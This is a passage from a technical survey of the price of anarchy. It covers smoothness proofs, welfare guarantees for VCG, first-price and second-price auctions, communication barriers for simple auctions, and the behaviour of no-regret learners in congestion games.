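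With M = 1,000 and B as the builder in the optimum, the worst distribution has A building the link slightly less than half of the time and nobody building it otherwise. B's average cost is about 500, and always building would cut it to 1. A's average cost is about 501, but it would be 1,000 if A never built, as in the optimum. B's regret of 499 cancels out the 499 that A saves, so this distribution meets the condition, with a total cost of 1,001. No-regret learners would not stay there, because B would do much better by always building, but a smoothness bound has to cover it.

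Nadav and Roughgarden therefore suggest a sharper test for coarse correlated equilibria, which gives each player a separate weight zᵢ ≥ 0. If

C(s) ≤ p · C(s*) + Σ zᵢ · (Cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ))

for every outcome s, then every coarse correlated equilibrium costs at most p times the optimum. Ordinary smoothness is the special case in which all the weights equal 1/(1 − μ) and p = λ/(1 − μ). In the example, a weight of 0 for A and about 2 for B brings the bound down from 1,001 to 2.999. It is still above 2 because the test compares A's cost only with never building, and ignores that A could always build. The price of the improvement is that the bound no longer holds when one player's regret merely offsets another's gain.

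### Weaker conditions and what they give up

The smoothness inequality need only hold for a single optimal outcome s* and every s, not for every pair of outcomes, because the proof uses no other pairs. This relaxation does not weaken the guarantee. Further relaxations give better bounds but cover fewer kinds of equilibrium.

Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos let the deviation that the proof considers for player i depend on that player's own current strategy, but not on anyone else's. The bound then holds for all correlated equilibria, because no player can gain from such a deviation in them, but it need not hold for coarse correlated equilibria.

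A similar trade-off arises when players can divide their traffic among several routes, as a freight company can with its trucks. *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games* (Roughgarden and Schoppmann, 2015) requires the inequality only for outcomes that are arbitrarily close together. This is enough because a company at equilibrium cannot gain even by shifting a tiny share of its trucks towards its routes in the optimum. The resulting bounds are the best possible for every set of cost functions that meets mild technical conditions, while ordinary smoothness bounds sometimes are not. But the tiny shift starts from what the company is doing now, so the guarantee extends to correlated equilibria, though not, in general, to coarse correlated ones. Roughgarden reports that the worst coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is worse, so no proof could extend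 the bound to all of them. To rely on the bound for learners, we need learning methods that meet the stricter regret test, which leads to correlated equilibria. *Pathwise Smooth Splittable Congestion Games and Inefficiency* (Raimondo, 2019) treats ordinary and local smoothness as special cases of a single condition.

Smoothness also gives poor bounds when the players' costs do not add up to the social cost. Tolls are the main example, because drivers pay them but the money is not lost to society. Suppose every player in an affine congestion game pays a tax equal to their cost, which doubles all private costs. Nobody's preferences change, so the equilibria and the price of anarchy stay the same, but the best ordinary smoothness bound rises from 2.5 to about 7.33. With subsidies, the players' costs can sum to less than the social cost, and then the ordinary definition does not apply.

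Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, solve this by bounding the change in private costs instead of their level. Write Jᵢ for what player i pays, including any tax. The new condition is

Σ Jᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Σ Jᵢ(s) + C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

At an equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so C(s) is at most the right-hand side and the bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before. Doubling all private costs no longer changes the bound, which is 2.5 again in the example. Chandan and colleagues prove that the new bound is exact for congestion games with any combination of taxes and subsidies. It also covers coarse correlated equilibria, so in this case the repair does not reduce the set of outcomes covered.

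They also show how to compute the price of anarchy with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The programme has two unknowns, ρ = (1 − μ)/λ and ν = 1/λ, and the price of anarchy is 1 divided by the largest feasible ρ. Each constraint describes a possible resource by its number of users at the equilibrium, its number at the optimum, and how many people use it in both. The number of constraints grows with the square of the number of players, so a computer can solve quite large cases. The solution also gives a worst-case game, and a modified programme finds the taxes that make the worst case as good as possible. The method requires a maximum number of players, costs that add up over resources, and cost functions built from a known list. It gives a number for each case, whereas the earlier proofs gave a formula.

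## How efficient are simple auctions with private information?

Nash equilibrium normally assumes that the players know each other's costs and payoffs, but bidders at an auction know only what the goods are worth to themselves. They have to guess what the goods are worth to others, and so does the seller. Getting the goods to the people who value them most requires finding out who those people are. A central mechanism does this by having bidders report everything they know, while a simple auction collects very little information and relies on competition.

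### A mechanism that reaches the optimum

In theory, an auctioneer can reach the optimum with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973. Each bidder reports a value for every possible bundle of goods. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder the amount by which their presence lowers the others' total value.

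Suppose two radio licences, East and West, are for sale. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and a single licence at nothing. Bidder 2 values East at 6, and bidder 3 values West at 7. The best allocation gives East to bidder 2 and West to bidder 3, for a total value of 13. Without bidder 2, the others could have had a total of 10. With bidder 2 present they get 7, so bidder 2 pays the difference, 3. By the same reasoning, bidder 3 pays 10 − 6 = 4. Each winner's payoff is 13 − 10 = 3, the total value minus what the others could have had without that winner. Bidders cannot influence what the others could have had without them, so they do best when the total value is as high as possible, and truthful reports achieve this. For a single good, this mechanism is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

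According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026), welfare is the only objective for which one mechanism is best whatever the bidders' values are. The auction that maximises revenue depends on how the values are distributed. Because VCG maximises welfare for any values, it is the natural benchmark for simpler auctions.

VCG is rarely practical when there are many goods. With m goods, a bidder has to report about 2ᵐ values, which is more than a million for 20 goods. The auctioneer must then find the best way to divide the goods, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. Revenue can also be low. In the example, the seller collects 7 although bidder 1 would have paid up to 10. Bidders must also trust the auctioneer to calculate the payments honestly.

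Often there is no single auctioneer. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) gives the example of independent sellers on eBay, who would have to agree on how to share the revenue to run a joint mechanism. If each seller runs a truthful auction separately, bidding truthfully in all of them may no longer be the best strategy. Sellers commonly auction each good separately, so with 20 goods a bidder submits 20 numbers instead of one for each of about a million bundles.

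### Equilibrium when values are private

The standard model assumes that each bidder's value vᵢ comes from a probability distribution that everyone knows, while only bidder i knows vᵢ itself. A strategy sᵢ is a rule that gives a bid for each value the bidder might have. The strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no bidder, whatever their value, can expect to gain from a different bid:

E[uᵢ(sᵢ(vᵢ), s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ))] for every bidder i, every value vᵢ and every bid b.

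Here uᵢ is the bidder's payoff, and E is the average over the other bidders' values, given vᵢ.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bids half their value. A bid of b then wins with probability 2b, so a bidder with value v has an expected profit of (v − b) · 2b. This is largest at b = v/2, so bidding half is an equilibrium. The bidder with the higher value always wins, so the outcome is efficient. The equilibrium is also efficient for any number of bidders whose values come independently from the same distribution.

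Differences between bidders cause inefficiency in first-price auctions. If one bidder's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2, the weaker bidder faces stiffer competition and bids more aggressively. In equilibrium, a weak bidder with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.46, while a strong bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.43 and loses.

Small changes in bidders' values can greatly affect efficiency, as Jin and Lu (2022) show with another pair of bidders in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*. Alice's value is always 2, and Bob's is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, Alice always bids 1 and wins. If Alice's value is 1 instead, no equilibrium is fully efficient. In one of them, Alice bids at random, and Bob wins 55 per cent of the time when his value is 3/4. Equilibria with more bidders seldom have a formula, so a general guarantee has to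 be proved without solving for them.

### A welfare guarantee for smooth auctions

Syrgkanis and Tardos adapted the smoothness condition for ordinary games to auctions. Welfare is the total value of the goods to the people who get them. Payments only move money to the seller, so welfare equals the bidders' payoffs plus the seller's revenue. Let a be the list of bids, R(a) the revenue and W*(v) the best possible welfare for the list of values v. An auction is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every v, each bidder has an alternative bid aᵢ*, possibly a random one, such that

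Σ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W*(v) − μ · R(a) for every list of bids a.

The alternative bid may depend on everybody's values but not on the others' bids. When prices are low, the condition guarantees that bidders could profit by bidding for the goods they would get in the optimum. If they cannot profit, prices must be high, and the seller's revenue counts towards welfare.

Suppose that the bidders know each other's values and a is a pure equilibrium. The proof for ordinary games then carries over, with the seller's revenue as an extra term:

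W(a) = Σ uᵢ(a) + R(a) ≥ Σ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) + R(a) ≥ λ · W*(v) + (1 − μ) · R(a).

If μ is at most 1, the last term is not negative, so W(a) is at least λ · W*(v). If μ is above 1, we use the fact that R(a) is at most W(a), because bidders who are free to stay out never pay more than their goods are worth to them. Replacing R(a) by W(a) and rearranging gives W(a) ≥ (λ/μ) · W*(v). In both cases, W(a) is at least λ/max(1, μ) of the optimum.

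In a first-price auction of one good, let v be the highest value and p the highest bid. Suppose the bidder with value v bids v/2 instead. If she wins, her payoff is v/2. If she loses, her payoff is 0, but someone else must have bid at least v/2, so v/2 − p is at most 0. Her payoff is therefore at least v/2 − p in both cases. Everyone else's alternative bid is 0, which cannot lose them money. The auction is therefore (1/2, 1)-smooth, and every equilibrium reaches at least half of the optimum.

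A random bid improves this to 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. The bidder draws a bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with probability density 1/(v − x). A winning bid of x has a payoff of v − x. Multiplying this by the density gives 1, so each unit of the range above p adds 1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore at least (1 − 1/e)v − p. If v is 100 and the highest rival bid p is 40, the bidder expects to gain about 63 − 40 = 23. The range stops at (1 − 1/e)v because the probabilities add up to 1 there.

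### Why private information need not weaken the guarantee

The proof above assumed that bidders know each other's values. The first-price auction doesn't need this assumption, because all bidders can apply the same formula to their own value. The formula never gives a bid above the bidder's value, so those who turn out not to have the highest value lose nothing by using it.

In most auctions of several goods, however, the right alternative bid depends on which goods the bidder would get in the optimum, and so on the other bidders' values. Syrgkanis and Tardos have the bidder draw an imaginary value for each rival from the known distributions and use the alternative bid that would be right for those values. If the real values are independent, the bidder's own value and the imaginary ones together have the same distribution as the real list of values, and they are independent of the rivals'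 actual bids. The smoothness inequality therefore holds on average, and the guarantee of λ/max(1, μ) extends to every Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

The argument breaks down if values are correlated, because a bidder's own value is then a clue to what the others will bid. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) shows how much correlation can worsen outcomes, using a routing game in which drivers know only their own possible routes. If the drivers' possible routes are independent of each other, the usual bound of 5/2 for affine costs still holds.

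Suppose there are 100 drivers and 110 roads, and the travel time on each road equals its number of drivers. Ten roads, picked at random, are open to everybody, and each driver is randomly given one of the other 100 as a private road. Drivers know which 11 roads they can use, but not which one is private. If they all took their private roads, the total time would be 100. But the 11 roads look alike to each driver, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose one at random. This crowds the shared roads, and the expected total is about 918. The ratio of the two totals grows with the square root of the number of drivers.

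The guarantee still holds when bidders' values are correlated if each alternative bid depends only on the bidder's own value. The first-price auction meets this condition, so its guarantee is 1 − 1/e even with correlated values. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016) report in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* that this is the best possible guarantee for correlated values.

### The exact loss in a first-price auction

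When bidders' values are independent, much less efficiency is lost in the worst case. Jin and Lu proved that every equilibrium of a first-price auction for one good then reaches at least 1 − 1/e² of the optimum, about 86.5 per cent, and that no higher guarantee is possible. The best earlier bounds placed this guarantee between 74.3 and 86.9 per cent.

The smoothness proof cannot find this number because it never uses independence, and with correlated values the loss really can be 1/e. It also asks only whether each bidder would gain from one particular alternative bid. Jin and Lu use the stronger fact that all bidders respond optimally to each other at once. They start from the distributions of the bids. If Bₖ(b) is the probability that bidder k bids at most b, then bidder i's value when bidding b must be

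b + 1 / Σ Bₖ′(b)/Bₖ(b), with the sum over the other bidders.

The bids therefore determine the values, and Jin and Lu could search for the worst equilibrium without first solving for any.

In the worst case, one strong bidder always has a value of 1 and faces a crowd of weaker bidders, none of whom matters much alone. The equilibrium is easiest to describe with a number t that runs from 1 to 2:

| For each t from 1 to 2 | |
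|---|---|
| Bid | 1 − t²e^(2−2t) |
| Value of a weaker bidder who makes this bid | 1 − te^(2−2t) |
| Probability that the strong bidder bids less | t²/4 |
| Probability that the whole crowd bids less | 4e^(2t−4)/t² |

The strong bidder's expected payoff is the margin t²e^(2−2t) times the probability of beating the crowd, which is 4/e² for every t. The strong bidder is therefore willing to bid at random in this range and will sometimes lose. At t = 1.5, for example, a weaker bidder with a value of about 0.45 bids 0.17, and if that is the crowd's highest bid, it wins 56 per cent of the time. The loss is then 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Averaged over all the cases in which the crowd wins, the loss comes to

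∫₁² 2(t − 1)/e² dt = 1/e²,

or 13.5 per cent of the optimum, which is always 1 here. Jin and Lu suggest that a loss this small may be acceptable, given the other merits of the first-price auction.

### Many auctions at once

The guarantee for one auction also holds for many simultaneous auctions, provided the goods don't need each other to be valuable. More precisely, it must be possible to describe each bidder's values with a set of price lists, each pricing every good, so that the value of any bundle is the highest total that any one list gives it. For example, a traveller who needs only one hotel room and values room A at 80 and room B at 60 can be described by two lists, one with 80 for A and 0 for B, and one with 0 for A and 60 for B. Both rooms together are then worth 80. Every value function with diminishing returns has this form.

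Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that if each auction is (λ, μ)-smooth and bidders have such values, then all the auctions together are (λ, μ)-smooth. In the proof, each bidder takes the list that gives the correct value for the bundle they get in the optimum, and acts in every auction as if the listed price were their value for that good. If room A is the traveller's room in the optimum, the traveller bids for A as if it were the only auction and the room were worth 80, and bids 0 for B. The smoothness inequalities for the separate auctions add up to one for the whole. The bidder may win a different bundle, but its true value is at least its total on the list, so the real payoff is at least as high as the one calculated from the list.

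Equilibria of any number of simultaneous first-price auctions therefore achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the optimal welfare, even though nobody knows in general what these equilibria look like. No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there are two goods and two bidders, and each bidder wants only one good, values either at 1, and may bid on only one. In one equilibrium each bidder picks a good at random, so each good sells with probability 3/4, and expected welfare is 3/2 instead of 2. With n bidders and n goods, the fraction of the optimum achieved falls towards 1 − 1/e as n grows.

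The guarantee is weaker if the auctions take place one after another. If each bidder needs only one good, a sequence of (λ, μ)-smooth auctions is (λ, μ + 1)-smooth, which guarantees about 32 per cent of the optimal welfare for first-price auctions. In the proof, bidders follow their usual strategy until the right good comes up, so the result relies on the weaker form of smoothness that covers only correlated equilibria.

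### Second-price auctions and overbidding

Simultaneous second-price auctions guarantee at least half of the optimum when bidders have diminishing returns and do not overbid. A bidder does not overbid if their bids on any set of goods add up to at most what that set is worth to them. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira proved this guarantee in 2008, and Roughgarden recast their argument as a smoothness proof.

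In the alternative bids, a bidder lists the goods it gets in the optimum, in any order, and bids on each the value that good adds to the ones before it. If there are two goods, worth 16 together, and the first is worth 10 alone, the bids are 10 and 6. The bidder bids 0 on all other goods.

Diminishing returns ensure that the goods the bidder wins this way are worth at least the sum of the bidder's bids on them. The bidder's payoff is therefore at least the sum, over the goods won, of the bidder's bid minus the highest rival bid. Including the goods the bidder loses can't raise this sum, because a rival bid at least as much for each of them. So the payoff is at least the value of the whole optimal bundle minus the highest bids on the goods in it. Added up over all bidders, these payoffs are at least W* minus the sum of all the highest bids. Since nobody overbids, that sum is at most the current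 welfare W. At an equilibrium, no bidder gains by switching to these bids, so W ≥ W* − W, and W is at least half of W*.

The loss can be this large. Suppose Ann values East at 2 and West at 1, Ben values East at 1 and West at 2, and each needs only one licence. Ann bids 1 on West and nothing on East, and Ben does the opposite. Each wins the licence they value less and pays nothing, because the other bid nothing on it, so each has a payoff of 1. Winning the other licence would mean paying 1, which also leaves a payoff of 1, so neither gains by switching. Total welfare is 2, and the optimum is 4.

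Without the restriction on overbidding, second-price auctions have no welfare guarantee. Suppose one bidder values a good at 1 and another at 0, but the second bids 1 and the first bids 0. The second bidder wins and pays nothing. The first would have to pay 1 to win and would gain nothing, so this is an equilibrium with a welfare of 0. In a single second-price auction, we can dismiss this equilibrium because bidding above your value never helps you. Syrgkanis and Tardos point out that this argument fails when several second-price auctions run together, because overbidding is then not always a clearly inferior strategy. Roughgarden notes that the guarantee weakens gradually as the largest factor by which bids exceed values grows. First-price auctions don't need the restriction, because winners pay what they bid.

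The half also depends on independent values. If they are correlated, the guaranteed fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of goods grows.

### When goods are worth more together

A bidder who needs a pair of licences may win only one and pay for something useless. Auction designers call this risk the exposure problem. Because of it, welfare in equilibrium can fall below 1 per cent of the optimum in simultaneous first-price auctions when many goods complement each other.

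Allowing bids on whole bundles does not necessarily help. In an example of Hartline's, 100 bidders each want a different one of 100 goods and value it at 1, while two more bidders each want all 100 and value the whole set at 1. The auctioneer accepts the compatible bids with the highest total, and the winners pay what they bid. If the two large bidders bid 1 and everyone else bids 0, a large bidder wins, and welfare is 1 instead of 100. The small bidders would win if they all bid a little over 1/100, but one acting alone would have to bid at least 1, so nobody gains by changing their own bid.

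Hartline separates the welfare loss in auctions where winners pay their bids into two factors. One is bidders' uncertainty about the bid needed to win, which can never reduce welfare by more than 1/e of the optimum. The other is harm to losing bidders that the winning bids don't reflect. It doesn't arise when only one good is for sale, but in the example it eliminates 99 per cent of the welfare.

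A cruder way of choosing winners reduces this loss. The auctioneer divides each bid by the square root of the number of goods it covers, then accepts bids from the highest result down whenever their goods are still available. In the example, a large bidder's bid of 1 counts as 0.1, so any small bidder can win by bidding slightly more than 0.1, and the bad equilibrium disappears. With m goods, the guarantee is (1 − 1/e)/√m of the optimum, or about 6 per cent for 100 goods. Hartline reports a 2015 result by Dütting and Kesselheim that no other auction of this kind can reduce the √m factor by more than a constant multiple.

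### A limit on every simple auction

In *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* (2014), Roughgarden proved that when goods can complement each other in any way, no simple auction can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum. The proof is based on how much bidders must communicate to find a good allocation, even if they cooperate fully. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains Noam Nisan's underlying construction.

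Suppose there are k bidders and a long list of ways to divide m goods among them, chosen so that one bidder's share in any division overlaps with every other bidder's share in every other division. Each bidder finds some of the divisions acceptable and gets a value of 1 only by receiving their full share in one of these. If all bidders accept the same division, a welfare of k is possible. If no two bidders accept the same division, at most one can be satisfied, so welfare is at most 1. To tell these cases apart, the bidders have to compare which divisions they accept. Because the length of the list can be exponential in m/k², this takes exponentially many messages.

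If every equilibrium of a simple auction were sure to reach more than 1/k of the optimum, the auction would provide a shortcut for telling which case holds. Someone could announce an equilibrium, and each bidder could check privately that they have no better bid and report the value they expect to get. Adding up the reports would then show which case it is. No such shortcut can exist, so no simple auction can have this guarantee.

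The argument requires an equilibrium with a description short enough to announce. If each bidder has N possible strategies, there is always an approximate equilibrium whose description grows only with the logarithm of N and the number of bidders. When bidders submit one bid for each of m goods, log N is proportional to m. In the VCG mechanism, log N is proportional to 2ᵐ, so the limit does not apply. Roughgarden counts an auction as simple if log N grows more slowly than exponentially in m.

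Simple auctions do better if bidders' values are subadditive, meaning that any two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their separate values. Nisan's construction satisfies this condition if we add 1 to every bidder's value for every non-empty bundle. The two cases then have a welfare of 2k and at most k + 1, so no simple auction can guarantee more than half of the optimum. Feldman, Fu, Gravin and Lucier had already proved in 2013 that simultaneous first-price auctions guarantee half for such bidders.

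These limits apply to equilibria in which bidders may ignore very small gains. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) leaves open whether they also apply to exact equilibria, but argues that a guarantee that fails when bidders overlook a tiny gain would be too brittle to mean much. Roughgarden has a similar result based on computing time instead of communication. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, if no fast algorithm can come close to the best allocation, then neither can the equilibria of any auction in which bidders can quickly work out their best response.

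Researchers still use this link between hardness and equilibria. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) studies advertising auctions in which software bids on the advertisers' behalf. The price of anarchy in these auctions is 2, and it is hard to approximate the best equilibrium within any constant factor below 2. Randomised auctions do better in some settings, but it is not known whether any does better in general.

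A planner faces the same communication limit, because it holds even for bidders who cooperate fully. The VCG mechanism avoids it only by collecting an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goods. With five goods, each bidder has only 31 bundles to value, so this is manageable, and a central mechanism may be worthwhile if the goods complement each other strongly. With 50 goods there are more than a quadrillion bundles, and the full mechanism is impractical unless the bidders' values have a much simpler structure.

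## Do the worst-case bounds describe how learners behave?

The extension theorem bounds the average cost for no-regret players, but it does not identify the outcomes they reach. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue that the equilibria behind the bounds are a poor guide to how learners behave. Learners often do much better than the worst equilibrium, and sometimes much worse than any equilibrium. None of the paper's results contradicts the extension theorem, but several limit what we can conclude from it.

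### Bad equilibria that learners leave

The potential Φ helps to show what learners do in the three-player game with small and large bundles, which reaches the bound of 5/2. When a player switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost, so any switch that cuts a player's own cost also lowers Φ.

| Players on the small bundle | Potential Φ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 15 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
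| 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

The bad equilibrium, in which everybody takes the large bundle, is at the highest point. A player who switches alone to the small bundle stays at the same height, so nobody gains by leaving. But if the other two players choose the small bundle with probabilities q and r, the large bundle costs the third player 2q + 2r more than the small one. When q and r are both 0.1, the large bundle costs 5.1 and the small one 4.7. The large bundle is therefore worse unless both of the others are certain to take it.

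Suppose the players learn gradually, so that Φ always falls until they reach an equilibrium. If each of them starts with some chance of taking either bundle, Φ starts below 12 and stays below it. The only equilibrium with Φ below 12 is the optimum, so the players end up there. Piliouras and colleagues prove that no such learning process can approach the bad equilibrium. Their result covers the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time version of exponential weights.

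In the four-player road network that also reaches the 5/2 bound, the bad equilibrium is more like a saddle point. Its potential is 8, compared with 4 at the optimum and 9 at two more congested outcomes. Learners who come near it slow down, then move away towards the optimum.

This happens in both games for the same reason. When a game reaches its smoothness bound, players are exactly indifferent about leaving the bad equilibrium, so learning can usually lead them away from it. Piliouras and colleagues prove this for the two games above and expect it to hold for other games that reach their bounds.

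The bound is then pessimistic for gradual learners, but it still holds, because players who are already at the bad equilibrium and move only when they gain will stay there. Bad equilibria can also attract learners, although the losses are then smaller. Suppose the small bundle in the three-player game carries an extra fixed charge f. A player who switches from the large bundle while the others stay now loses f, and players who all start with less than an f/4 chance of taking the small bundle drift to the bad equilibrium. With f = 0.4, this threshold is 10 per cent and the bad equilibrium costs 2.08 times the optimum. With f = 2, the threshold is 50 per cent and half of all starting points lead to the bad equilibrium under the replicator dynamic, but the ratio is only 1.25.

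### What low regret permits

Players can have no regret while playing a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do. Suppose two people each choose one of two servers in every round, and each person's cost is the number of people on their server. They can also pay a fee of 0.4 that buys nothing. Paying the fee is strictly dominated by using the same server without it.

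Suppose the two people swap servers every round, so that they never share one, and both pay the fee every time. Each has an average cost of 1.4. Someone who always used the first server and never paid the fee would share it half the time, for an average cost of 1.5. Neither person has any regret, although both play a dominated strategy in every round.

Piliouras and colleagues also construct a learning method that does this. Each player follows a stored schedule until the costs they observe differ from the ones they expect, then switches permanently to a standard no-regret method, so the usual guarantee holds against any opponent. But the players need compatible schedules from the start, and ordinary methods would not keep paying the fee. Under exponential weights, for instance, the strategy with the fee does 0.4 worse each round than the same strategy without it, so its relative weight keeps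 shrinking.

The stricter regret test, which leads to correlated equilibria, rules out dominated strategies altogether. A player who keeps paying the fee would regret not replacing each choice with its free version. Piliouras and colleagues show that an intermediate test, which gradient-based learning methods pass, does not rule out dominated strategies. In one of their examples, both players use a dominated strategy 20 per cent of the time and still pass.

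In the server example, the total cost is 2.8 per round against an optimum of 2. The ratio of 1.4 is well below 5/2, so the theorem holds. But the theorem concerns only the average social cost, which can be good even when learners make foolish choices.

A ratio below 5/2 is not evidence that people are choosing sensibly, because an outcome can satisfy the bound even when everyone does worse than they could guarantee for themselves. Suppose ten people choose between two servers, and each person's cost is the number of people on their server. If all ten use the same server, their total cost is 100 against an optimum of 50, a ratio of 2. Each has a cost of 10, but could have guaranteed an expected cost of 5.5 by tossing a coin, whatever the others did. Players without regret would not stay in this outcome, because the other server is empty.

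Passing even the stricter test does not make play predictable. Piliouras and colleagues describe a game with six players and two strategies each in which the replicator dynamic is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Every player's total regret still stays below a fixed limit under both tests, and the players' average strategies converge to a mixed equilibrium. They built the game by giving a twin to each population in a chaotic three-population model that Telmo Peixe and Alexandre Rodrigues published in 2022. The chaos lasts only if the twins start out identical. In simulations, a difference of about one part in 100,000 was enough to separate them, and play then settled into one of several repeating cycles, depending on the exact difference.

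This does not conflict with the theorem either. Roughgarden had noted that the no-regret condition "does not preclude highly oscillatory behavior". His theorem bounds the average cost over all rounds, including the high-cost ones. But a network operator cannot use it to predict how much traffic will use a particular link tomorrow.

### When the first user pays very little

The 5/2 bound assumes that each resource has a cost of the form ax + b, where neither a nor b is negative. Piliouras and colleagues point out that an ordinary resource can have a negative b. Suppose a machine takes one second to do a job but needs a one-second reset between jobs. If x people share it, the cost to each is 2x − 1 seconds, or 1 for one user, 3 for two and 5 for three. The cost is always positive and rises with each added user, but b is −1. Curves fitted to data often have negative coefficients too.

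The smoothness method still works for this machine. Let a resource have z users at the equilibrium and y at the optimum. The game is (13/5, 2/5)-smooth if

(2z + 1) · y ≤ (13/5)(2y − 1) · y + (2/5)(2z − 1) · z

for all whole numbers y and z from 0 upwards. If y = 0, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is not negative. Otherwise, multiplying by 5/2 and collecting terms gives

13y² − 9y − 5yz + 2z² − z ≥ 0.

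For y = 1, the left-hand side is 2(z − 1)(z − 2), which is never negative for a whole number z. For y of 2 or more, its minimum over all z is (79y² − 82y − 1)/8, which is positive. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (13/5)/(3/5) = 13/3, or about 4.33.

The three-player game reaches this bound if each u costs 2x − 1 and each v costs twice that. When everyone takes the large bundle, each player pays 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 and would pay the same, 3 + 10 = 13, after switching alone to the small bundle. When everyone takes the small bundle, each player pays 1 + 2 = 3.

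The ratio becomes unbounded only when the second user's cost can be any multiple of the first user's. Suppose a resource costs 1 for a single user and each further user adds a. The condition that b is not negative means that a is at most 1. In the three-player game, let the cost of each v be a times that of each u. The large bundles are still an equilibrium, with a ratio of

(1 + 2a + 2a²)/(1 + a).

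This is 5/2 for a = 1, 13/3 for a = 2 and about 20 for a = 10, and it grows without limit as a increases.

Piliouras and colleagues prove the same point with only two players. There are two servers, and each costs a lone user ε² and two users ε apiece. If both players choose at random, the expected total cost is ε + ε², while the optimum is 2ε². With ε = 0.01, the ratio is 50.5. Sharing a server adds less than 0.01 to each user's cost, so the ratio can be large even when cost rises slowly with load. In their second example, the ratio can be made arbitrarily high at a pure equilibrium.

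So 5/2 is not a universal guarantee for costs that rise in a straight line. Roughgarden's tightness theorem still applies when the intercept is negative, but the exact bound may then be infinite. Anyone fitting a cost function to data should calculate the bound for that function and check how well the data determine the first user's cost. If the estimate of that cost is close to zero, a small error in it can change the bound greatly.

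### Learners who react too strongly

The most serious example is traffic with a continuum of drivers, where the equilibrium is essentially unique and lies at the bottom of a bowl-shaped potential. Learners converge to it if they take small steps, but with large steps they can overshoot it back and forth indefinitely.

Take two identical roads, each with a travel time of xᵖ when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The equilibrium and the optimum both split the traffic evenly, so the price of anarchy of this network is 1. Drivers learn by exponential weights with a fixed learning rate. If a fraction x takes the first road today, the ratio of drivers on the first road to drivers on the second changes overnight by a factor of

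exp(−a · (xᵖ − (1 − x)ᵖ)),

where a measures how strongly drivers react. It is roughly the learning rate times the longest possible delay.

Piliouras and colleagues prove that drivers who start near the even split return to it if a is below 2ᵖ⁺¹/p. Above that level, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which the first road carries a fraction σ of the drivers one day and 1 − σ the next. As a increases, σ approaches 0 and the total travel time approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum. In networks whose travel times are polynomials of degree p, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total travel time to the optimum grows only in proportion to p/ln p.

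Suppose p = 4 and a full road takes an hour. If drivers split evenly between the two roads, the journey takes 3.75 minutes, but this split is unstable if a is above 8. With a = 10, about 99.2 per cent of the drivers end up on one road each day. They spend 58 minutes on it, see that the other road was almost empty, and nearly all switch to it the next day. Their average journey takes about 15.4 times as long as at the optimum, compared with 2.151 times as long at the worst equilibrium in any network of this degree.

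The extension theorem does not apply here, because the drivers' regret never vanishes. In the cycle, a driver's average travel time is σᵖ⁺¹ + (1 − σ)ᵖ⁺¹. Somebody who always took the same road would find it nearly empty half the time, for an average of (σᵖ + (1 − σ)ᵖ)/2. The difference is the regret per day:

(1/2 − σ) · ((1 − σ)ᵖ − σᵖ).

This daily regret is positive whenever σ is below 1/2 and is the same every day, so total regret grows in proportion to time. In the example, a driver averages 57.7 minutes but could average 29.1 by picking either road and staying on it. The game is still smooth, but the no-regret assumption fails. Exponential weights guarantees vanishing regret only if the steps are small enough for the size of the costs and the number of rounds.

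Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that such cycles can involve regret that grows in proportion to time, but they object that the small steps are unrealistic. With m routes and travel times of degree p, a guarantee that is meaningful relative to the optimal cost needs steps of order 1/mᵖ, and the time to converge then grows at least in proportion to m²ᵖ. With ten routes and degree 4, convergence would take of order 100 million rounds, or more than 250,000 years of daily commuting.

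The right learning rate also depends on things that individual drivers do not know, such as the amount of traffic. If travel time equals the amount of traffic on the road, a learning rate of 0.01 is stable with 300 units of traffic and unstable with 500. Bielawski and colleagues showed in 2025 that chaos can also arise when groups of drivers learn at different rates, so mixing fast and slow learners does not necessarily help.

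Gradient descent has the same problem as exponential weights. Piliouras and colleagues give an example in which drivers shift between two roads in proportion to the difference in travel time. The second road always takes 2/3 of an hour. The first takes 2x/3 hours when a share x of drivers uses it, for x up to 0.7, and its travel time rises steeply after that. The share on the first road can go from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and back to 0.1. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a cycle of length three implies that the system also has chaotic paths.

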